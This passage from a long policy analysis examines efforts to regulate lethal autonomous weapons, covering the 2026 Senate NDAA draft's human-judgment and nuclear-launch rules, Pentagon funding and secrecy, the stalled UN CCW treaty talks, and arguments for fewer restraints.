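At the same hearing Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, compared the arrival of AI with that of the atomic bomb. She thought Congress should set "left and right limits" and that a private company should not decide the rules. The Pentagon's own position lends her argument some support. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. If suppliers may not add their own limits, the law is the main outside limit left, and Congress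 can change it.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona framed the case for limits around responsibility. On June 4 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which would set requirements for human judgment whenever the department's autonomous weapons use force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes its aim as keeping authority over lethal force with humans. Four days later Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which also covers the design and safety of semi-autonomous weapons.

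A bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, shaped the committee's draft. Reed is the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the top Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee. Their bill keeps the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate human judgment and would make it binding. The Republican majority agreed to include the bill in the draft, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The committee left out a stricter rule on nuclear weapons that Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted.

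Some of these senators pursued separate bills, but most bills never reach a vote. The NDAA has passed every year for half a century, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

### The Senate committee's rules

The committee finished its draft on June 10. The Arms Control Association gives the most detailed account of the rules, which would partly repeat the directive and partly go beyond it.

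**Human judgment.** The directive's standard calls for a design that allows appropriate human judgment, but the Senate text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. The text covers how the military uses a weapon as well as how engineers design it. For the loitering munition, giving the commander controls for time and area would no longer be enough. The department would also have to make sure that commanders used them with care. The text adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

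Operators must be able to supervise the system, receive adequate data from it, and intervene or end its operation. The munition can easily meet this rule with a person in or on the loop. With humans out of the loop, compliance depends on how officials interpret the rule. Read strictly, it excludes a munition that nobody can contact after launch. Under a looser reading, a radio link that works until the enemy jams it would allow supervision, and a timer that ends the flight would count as a way to end the munition's operation. The committee probably did not intend the strict reading, because it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons.

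The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The crew of a Phalanx gun can switch off its automatic mode, but nobody can take over a munition that has lost contact with its operator and begun to dive. The directive addresses a comparable problem by letting the weapon end the attack on its own. If Congress wants to permit such munitions, the final law would need similar wording.

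**Target records.** The military would have to keep the data and logic a system used to select its targets. Such records might have settled whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya acted autonomously. They will be hard to keep for a loitering munition, which destroys its memory when it strikes. The munition would have to transmit its records before striking, and the jamming that makes autonomy attractive would also block the transmission. If the system uses a neural network, the record of its "logic" may be only a picture and a confidence score.

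The draft would write the senior review into law and add criteria for testing and evaluation. It would also require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that weapons meet the directive's standard for realistic trials. This mainly gives an existing rule the force of law. The director's office still faces the proposed cut of two-thirds, but Congress sets its budget and could restore the money.

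A central incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most valuable. If a munition's software marks a bus as an armoured vehicle and the operator rejects it, nobody is hurt, so nobody has a reason to investigate. A few hundred such entries would show how often the software makes that mistake in real terrain, which reviewers need to know before they approve a version without an operator.

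**Nuclear launch.** The draft forbids using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Democratic Senator Ed Markey and three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, sought such a ban in 2023. This rule is much firmer than the one on human judgment because it contains no word like "appropriate" that the Pentagon could interpret loosely.

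The nuclear ban is also narrow. Gillibrand's bill of June 2 would have banned the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and the committee did not adopt that part. Under the draft, a person would have to decide to launch, but software could propose the targets. A president with only minutes to decide might have little chance to question them.

Another clause weakens the draft as a check on the department. It would require weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy" as well as international law, treaties and the rules of engagement. The department writes that policy, so it could change part of what the statute requires without asking Congress.

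### The House bill and the final negotiations

Two House measures address the department's AI, but neither sets a standard for the use of force. The House bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would overlap with the Senate's repository but cover all the department's AI, including office software unrelated to weapons. The House committee's version also contained a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports.

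The incident programme could still help to supervise weapons. A bug found in image-recognition software at a headquarters might also exist in a drone, and a department-wide register is more likely to reveal the connection than one for weapons alone. But if the final law kept the House's programme and dropped the Senate's rules, Congress would learn more about faults without setting any limit on autonomous weapons.

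The House narrowly passed its bill on July 22, largely on party lines. MeriTalk reports the vote as 219 to 206, but *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports it as 216 to 212.

The Senate bill had already stalled. On July 14 a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats opposed it because of the president's military actions against Iran and the size of the budget. They did not object to the rules on autonomous weapons, which their own colleagues had largely written. A drawback of using the NDAA is that a provision with support in both parties can wait for months while lawmakers fight over something else in the same bill.

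Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a common text. In early December they expected to release it within days, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of December 4, none of the Senate's rules had become law, and nobody outside the talks could say which of them the text kept because it was not yet public.

The last steps can go quickly, as they did with the previous year's bill. The committees released an agreed text on December 8, 2025. The House approved it 312 to 112 two days later, the Senate approved it 77 to 20 on December 17, and the president signed it the next day (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Members had little time to restore anything the negotiators had taken out.

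A committee's approval is weak evidence that a rule will become law. Eastland notes that the White House typically lobbies for its last changes at this stage. In 2025 the chip maker Nvidia, with White House backing, got negotiators to remove a measure that would have given American companies first claim on advanced AI chips. The Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include robust limits in the final act. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce their proposals.

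### The money for the Defense Autonomous Working Group

Congress can also restrain a weapon by refusing to fund it, without having to agree on what human judgment means. The NDAA sets policy and authorises spending, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains, but the Pentagon usually gets its money from separate appropriations acts, so lawmakers have two chances each year to object to a programme.

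The largest test so far is the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. It had $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $55 billion for fiscal 2027, about 244 times as much.

The administration appears to have made most of that request through reconciliation, an unusual route that lets a simple majority pass a spending bill. It sought about $1.1 trillion of its defence budget through ordinary appropriations, which need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and another $350 billion through reconciliation. The reconciliation part included $53.6 billion for a drone initiative, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so it presumably contained nearly all of the working group's money.

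The way Congress funds a programme affects oversight. Under ordinary appropriations, Congress votes on a programme every year, and members can ask what the last year's money produced. Reconciliation would let one party fund the expansion in a single vote. The Pentagon argued that it needed this flexibility for large one-time investments. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated".

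In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget. The bill includes an additional $3 billion for the working group, which is about 5% of what the administration wanted but about 13 times the group's budget for the year before.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* listed drone technology among the areas that needed more money, so the smaller figure is not evidence of caution about autonomous weapons. The committee objected to the budgeting, arguing that progress required steady yearly increases, which "one-time infusions of cash" could not replace. The House Armed Services Committee also proposed to take nearly $137 million from research on the Air Force's robotic wingmen. That would cut a particular programme,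 but not necessarily because of its autonomy.

By early December Congress had not approved a final fiscal 2027 budget for the working group. The reconciliation bill seemed very unlikely to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, and the two chambers had not agreed on total spending. Government funding was due to expire after December 11. Negotiators were discussing a stopgap of about three months, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports. A stopgap normally holds programmes near the previous year's level, so the group might have to continue on roughly $225 million a year unless lawmakers made an exception. A dispute over budget procedure has thus held back the group's expansion more than any rule about human judgment has.

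Congress can use funding more precisely than this. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Armed Services Committee's draft, would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel funds until the committee gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Lawmakers could attach the same condition to the yearly report on autonomous weapons. The existing law on waivers has no such penalty for a late or empty notice.

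### What the bill leaves to the Pentagon

Critics of the Senate draft say that it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Pentagon could therefore keep its current interpretation, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms does not require a human in the loop. The statute's central rule would then permit loitering munitions that nobody watches.

Supporters can point to the more concrete rules. An inspector can check whether a munition has a way to end its flight or whether the Army kept its target records, while nobody can measure whether judgment was "appropriate". In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy group's statement, Rocco welcomed the repository and the required reviews for similar reasons. There is also a good case for some vagueness, since a single strict definition might rule out the Phalanx along with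 the munition.

Congress could keep the flexible phrase for weapons that attack missiles and set a minimum requirement for those that hunt vehicles or people on land, such as having someone see the target before each strike. The Senate draft does not appear to make this distinction, although Pentagon reviewers already treat defence against missiles differently from attacks on people.

The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. This instruction could affect how officials resolve doubtful cases, though lawmakers may reasonably want both many weapons and careful rules for them. An official deciding whether a jammed radio link still "allows for supervision" would find one clause that favours caution and another that favours deployment. The committee also wants the department to adopt agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself,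 "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The committee supports a separate command for robotic and autonomous forces, whose officers would have an interest in expanding those forces.

Michael's remark that policy will change more often suggests a practical objection to any statute. Congress amends the NDAA only once a year, while engineers may retrain a drone's software every few weeks. This is a strong reason to keep technical thresholds out of the law. It applies less to rules such as the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which should not need revision when the software improves.

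Oversight also depends on elections. After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats were due to take control of both chambers, and they promised intense scrutiny of the Pentagon and its contracts. Under the same reporting duties, lawmakers could therefore ask much harder questions in 2027 than in 2026. A later majority friendly to the president could leave the reports unread.

### What secrecy keeps from legislators

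Legislators can act only on what they know. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for autonomous cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They proposed that a government notify an oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. They then asked whether existing bodies could lawfully receive it.

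One study compared the intelligence committees of the US Congress with oversight bodies in Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia. It scored each on five points: legal access to secret material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish a finding, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six had some form of legal access to secret material and could meet in closed session.

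However, the proposed notice would concern a particular operation that is about to begin or already running, and several of the laws that give these bodies access to secrets exclude information about such operations. Australia's committee, for example, is not allowed to review particular operations. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could receive the notice today, and only for covert action under intelligence law. For military cyber operations, the defence committees get a quarterly briefing that covers all the operations together.

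The scores are the researchers' own reading of the statutes. To check them, the researchers had a language model score the same bodies in three runs, with a sixth question about particular operations. The runs agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53% of cases, mostly because the researchers had given higher scores. All three runs found that only the American committees could clearly receive such a notice. The researchers accept that this check doesn't replace a second human expert.

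The result applies less directly to drones. These exclusions do not block the notices under Directive 3000.09, because those notices go to the defence committees and concern weapons rather than operations. Physical attacks also come under different rules. American law requires written notice within 48 hours of sensitive military operations, a category defined mainly as missions to kill or capture particular people. A strike by the loitering munition on a column of tanks would not clearly qualify. The defence committees could therefore know that the Army has the munition and that someone waived its review, but not where the Army used it or what it hit.

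Malik and colleagues also point to a weakness that their own proposal shares with the waiver law. If a duty to notify begins only when officials make a certain finding, they can avoid the duty by not making the finding. Malik and colleagues propose attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. For the loitering munition, that would mean notifying Congress whenever the Army fields a weapon able to choose its own targets, whatever category the Army puts it in.

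They would also let the oversight body hold closed sessions to question the officials who carried out the internal review, because it is harder to give consistent false testimony than to write a false notice. This is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it.

Congress can also get information from contractors, who know how the weapons they build performed in trials. Contractors may become a less independent source, however. Defense Daily reports that in late 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests.

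## The case for a binding treaty

Even if Congress passed the strictest version of the Senate's rules, they would bind only American forces, and a later Congress could repeal them if a rival seemed to benefit from having no such rules. Supporters of a treaty see this as a reason for many states to accept the same limits. Each state would then give up less by keeping to them, and none could escape them by rewriting its own policy.

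The best-known supporters of a binding treaty are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups. Austria and Brazil are prominent among the governments that support one. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2025), recalled that she and the UN secretary-general had jointly asked states in October 2023 to open negotiations, aiming for a treaty by the end of 2026.

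### Why national limits may not last

A government is most likely to drop a limit when it is losing a war or fears falling behind a rival. Directive 3000.09 makes this easy, since one official can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Leaving the CCW or one of its protocols is harder, because a party must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over.

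In peacetime, however, an American president may find a treaty easier to abandon than a statute. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without a vote in Congress, which he would have needed to repeal a statute.

A treaty could also settle what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Austria's warning against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". For example, two allies fighting the same war might agree that a commander must take precautions, but disagree about whether checking the area before launch is enough or somebody must see each target.

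Supporters want a treaty soon because armies would have more to give up once they have bought autonomous weapons and trained with them. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in urging states to act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The UN human rights office also fears that weapons that target people will reach armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty could reduce the number of factories that make and sell drones built for this purpose, though it would not stop a criminal from adapting a commercial one.

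### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricting others, an approach that diplomats call two-tier.

One ban would cover *unpredictable* autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control. A munition that kept learning in flight would be an obvious candidate, because it could behave differently from the version engineers tested. The other would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

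The ICRC treats people differently from tanks partly because a tank's shape is nearly enough for a sensor to identify it as a military object, while a person's shape shows very little about whether they may lawfully be attacked. A wounded or surrendering soldier is protected by law, and a farmer may carry a rifle. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said the systems do not understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentification is "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

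In 2021, the ICRC called for limits on how armies use all other autonomous weapons. The loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles would meet some of these limits but not others.

| Limit | What the ICRC asks for | Effect on the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Objects that are military by nature | Tanks qualify; a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed does not |
| Place, duration and scale | A bounded area and period, and a limited number of strikes | One munition over a 10 km square for 40 minutes may qualify; a swarm of a hundred is more doubtful |
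| Situation | Places without civilians or civilian objects | An empty desert qualifies; the edge of a town does not |
| Supervision | A person who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time | A munition with a human on the loop qualifies until jamming cuts the link |

The ICRC's proposed limits avoid one common objection to a ban because they would still allow the automatic mode of a Phalanx gun, which fires at missiles over the sea and has a crew that can switch it off. But the supervision rule conflicts with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep fighting when the radio fails. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would break the rule even over an empty desert, where it might endanger no civilians. Negotiators would have to either ban such weapons or accept strict limits on place and time instead of supervision.

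### How one party can block the CCW

The CCW is a short convention with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be another protocol. The last protocol to restrict a new type of weapon was the one on blinding lasers in 1995, though a 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives after a war.

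The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. An objector can do this without opposing the text itself, because the agenda, the list of speakers and the length of a meeting also need agreement. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

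A protocol binds only the states that join it, but it can also affect outsiders, so states that don't plan to join may still have reason to block it. Allies that had joined might refuse to buy a forbidden weapon or let foreign forces keep it on their soil, and companies might stop making it. India told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies, and a treaty could stigmatise them even for countries that never signed it.

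States agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the convention, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and then a formal group of government experts took over. That group also worked by consensus and later produced 11 non-binding principles. At the 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing it. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support, and the conference settled for ten more days of talks in 2022. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on September 4, 2026.

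### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's report contains a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons, which its members had been unable to agree on for years. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said he understood the description to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for, according to a United Nations transcript.

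The chair's reading differs from the Pentagon's definition, under which the same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its intended use. On his reading, a loitering munition with an automatic mode would seem to count as autonomous even if its crews always kept a human in the loop. His reading matches the Pentagon's on what counts as a specific target group.

The report also states that international humanitarian law applies, that observing it requires "control and human judgment", and that people remain accountable. The phrase combines "control", the word campaigners prefer, with "judgment", the word the United States prefers. Delegations disagree about what it means. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Italy said that people may exercise control and judgment indirectly.

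Agreement required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the final text no longer asked for reliability, predictability or traceability, although every earlier version had. Traceability would help investigators establish why a munition selected a particular vehicle, which is also the purpose of the Senate's rule on target records. Mexico regretted the lack of firmer provisions on testing and on preventing bias. The ICRC (2026) had considered an earlier version of the elements good enough to fulfil the group's mandate, but it wanted several critical additions in any binding treaty.

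Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) cites a senior diplomat who said that Washington had hardened its position over the previous six months and had formally approached at least six governments for support. One diplomat took these approaches as a sign that the Americans wanted an agreement. The United States did join the consensus, and its delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment.

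### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On October 29, 2026, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

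A majority of similar size, 164 states, had supported the first resolution on the subject in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The new wording was more ambitious than that of 2025, when the UN General Assembly had asked states only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Committee texts go on to the full Assembly, which usually votes on them in December. Even a resolution of the full Assembly would not oblige any state to negotiate.

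Some of the 163 governments that voted yes may not be ready to sign a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts about 130 that support a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that were willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, barely half of the convention's 128 members.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and stalled within hours. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. IBTimes UK reports that no other state backed the Russian demand. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

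Before the UN talks, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that this effort did not succeed. Campaigners and the ICRC wanted negotiations to take one year, while the United States had offered five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

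The conference ended on November 21 by giving the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and recommend its legal force. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". A binding protocol remains possible, but one state can still block it in 2028.

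The result is better than another round of the old talks. The experts must now write an instrument, not just elements of one, and address whether it should be legally binding, a question the earlier mandate let them avoid. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Procedural quarrels also kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules, at a time when civilian casualties are rising.

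Russia did most of the obstructing. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had not negotiated in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. Israel had also signalled that it would oppose binding rules. Military Times lists India and Turkey as supporters of the American position.

Accounts of the European positions conflict. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a new binding law. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, includes France and Germany among at least 50 states seeking a strict timetable for binding rules. At the September meeting, France accepted that a new mandate could be for negotiations but did not insist that the result be binding, which may explain why reports put it on both sides.

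### Existing law, definitions and verification

The main American objection is that the law already covers these weapons. A working paper of November 4 argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that such rules would not create a separate regime for the countries that ratified a treaty. According to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, which draws on Newsweek, the paper also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia made a similar argument in September and added that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

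The objection that existing law is sufficient works well against only part of the ICRC's proposal, the ban on the most unpredictable systems. The law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so this ban would add little except clarity. But existing law lets an army attack enemy soldiers, and no treaty forbids it to use software to choose them, so a ban on weapons that target people would be new. A limit on a munition's flying time or search area would also be new. Opponents of these measures are arguing that the present rules are strict enough, which is a judgment about policy as much as about law.

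The September text is also a problem for them. Brazil complained that the text did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. If states agreed about what the law already requires, repeating it should have been easy.

The objection about definitions was stronger before September. In a 2024 submission, the United States said that the lack of agreement about which weapons were at issue had led to different views about the outcome. The group has now agreed on a provisional description. Two years of drafting may overturn the chair's reading of it, but negotiators usually refine definitions during a negotiation, not before it.

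Verification is the hardest of the three problems. An inspector can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but a single software setting might determine whether a loitering munition needs a person's approval for each target, and soldiers could change that setting after the inspector left. Checking the code would require access to software that governments and companies guard closely. Turkey has already said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

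A state that kept its promise would therefore struggle to prove it, and its rivals would have reason to suspect cheating. There is some precedent for this worry, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban, which had no inspections. Yet states appear to have largely observed the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors either, perhaps because armies saw little use for such lasers. An unverified ban seems to hold best when breaking it brings little advantage, but a weapon that can keep fighting through jamming offers a significant one.

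Outsiders could check some parts of a treaty more easily than others. They could not confirm that a commander had exercised judgment, but they could see an arms maker advertising a drone for hunting people. Investigators who recovered a munition after a strike could look for a timer or a target record. States could also publish the results of their weapons reviews. These measures would probably miss a careful cheat, but they would make open production and sale harder.

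### What the landmine and cluster-munition treaties suggest

After the failure of 2021, Human Rights Watch proposed moving negotiations out of the CCW, as states had done twice before. CCW talks on anti-personnel landmines produced only restrictions in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations. States adopted that ban in 2008. Neither process gave the major military powers a veto, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty.

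Both treaties still achieved a good deal. More than 160 states joined the landmine ban, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although they have risen since. The bans also had some effect in states that had not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak demand and the political climate.

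The war in Ukraine showed the limits of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Russia, which had joined neither treaty, used both weapons. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a delivery of anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

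These withdrawals weaken the argument that a treaty will restrain governments when national policy does not. The five governments came under the kind of pressure that treaty supporters worry about, and they left. But they had to announce their decisions and wait six months, and more than 150 other members stayed. The landmine treaty has a rule like the CCW's, which prevented Ukraine from completing a withdrawal while it was at war. But Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and the rule did not make it comply. In 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, a step that the text does not provide for and that several members disputed.

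Autonomous weapons are a less promising subject for such a treaty than landmines were. Landmines were an old technology, and many armies thought they could manage without them. Photographs of children who had lost their legs made the campaign against mines easy to understand. Armies now see autonomy as a growing advantage, and investigators can seldom show that a particular victim died because software chose the target. States also protected advanced weapons when they negotiated the cluster-munition treaty. It exempts munitions with only a few bomblets that each detect and engage a single target, if they meet other conditions, because negotiators thought the bomblets' sensors would reduce harm to civilians.

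Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can build and operate these weapons. That is about right for restraining the United States, Russia or Israel in a major war, but a ban among a hundred states would still help limit the weapons' spread by closing markets to exporters and discouraging some suppliers of parts.

Many supporters of regulation also hesitate to move the talks out of Geneva. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW brings rival military powers together. Panama suggested examining Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. A single state could not block the conference, but it could probably still block the protocol, since protocols are customarily adopted by consensus. The states that want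 binding rules can therefore wait until 2028 for a text that Russia and the United States might accept, or write a stricter one sooner without them.

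## The case for fewer restraints

While diplomats in Geneva look for new limits on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's leaders have begun to loosen the procedures that delay such weapons. They see delay as dangerous because soldiers can die while a weapon that might have protected them awaits approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Pentagon's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) that drone technology was advancing so quickly that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

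### The argument in its supporters' terms

Much of the argument is that people can't approve shots fast enough. Suppose 40 attack drones approach a base at 50 metres per second, and the base's radar detects them 3 km away, a minute before they arrive. An operator who needs five seconds to check each drone and approve a shot can deal with 12 of them, and the other 28 get through. More operators would help, but an attacker can probably add drones more cheaply than the base can add trained people. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports Hegseth as saying that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread "low-cost, high-precision strike".

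Supporters also point to jamming, which can cut a drone's link to its operator. Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can do the same (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects American units to face jamming "across the spectrum" while autonomous systems hunt them (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026). In April he had called autonomous weapons a "key and essential part of everything we do" (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026).

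Supporters of fewer restraints argue that rivals will build such weapons whatever the United States does. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns that American forces could bring "a dial-up mindset" to a fight at machine speed. Scale AI sells AI to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but many officers with no such interest share the worry.

Finally, machines may save lives. A robot can drive into a minefield in a soldier's place. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known academic case that civilians could benefit too. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which machines don't feel. Because a machine has no life to protect, its designers can also make it hold fire until it has better evidence, even if the enemy may destroy it first. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which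 fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He thinks machines may one day behave better than the soldiers they replace, though not perfectly.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the policy on autonomous weapons needs updating. He didn't say which safeguards he would drop, but his view matters because he is one of the officials who can stop a weapon in the senior review.

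### A strategy, a doctrine and a new command

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that applied this reasoning across the department. In it he told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy also launched "Pace-Setting Projects", one of which develops AI agents to manage battles. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of such agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. As he described it, the network is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

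The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems, but only if the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI require them. This gives planners a reason to prepare for such weapons, although the doctrine does not approve any. It also holds commanders responsible for the timing and effects of attacks, warns against relying too much on AI, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

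A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun unless "AI" is defined narrowly. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, offers a narrow definition that leaves out older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, because they follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can in principle specify completely. Some commanders also reject the doctrine's direction. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes one who distinguishes AI that supports the steps from finding a target to striking it from AI that controls them.

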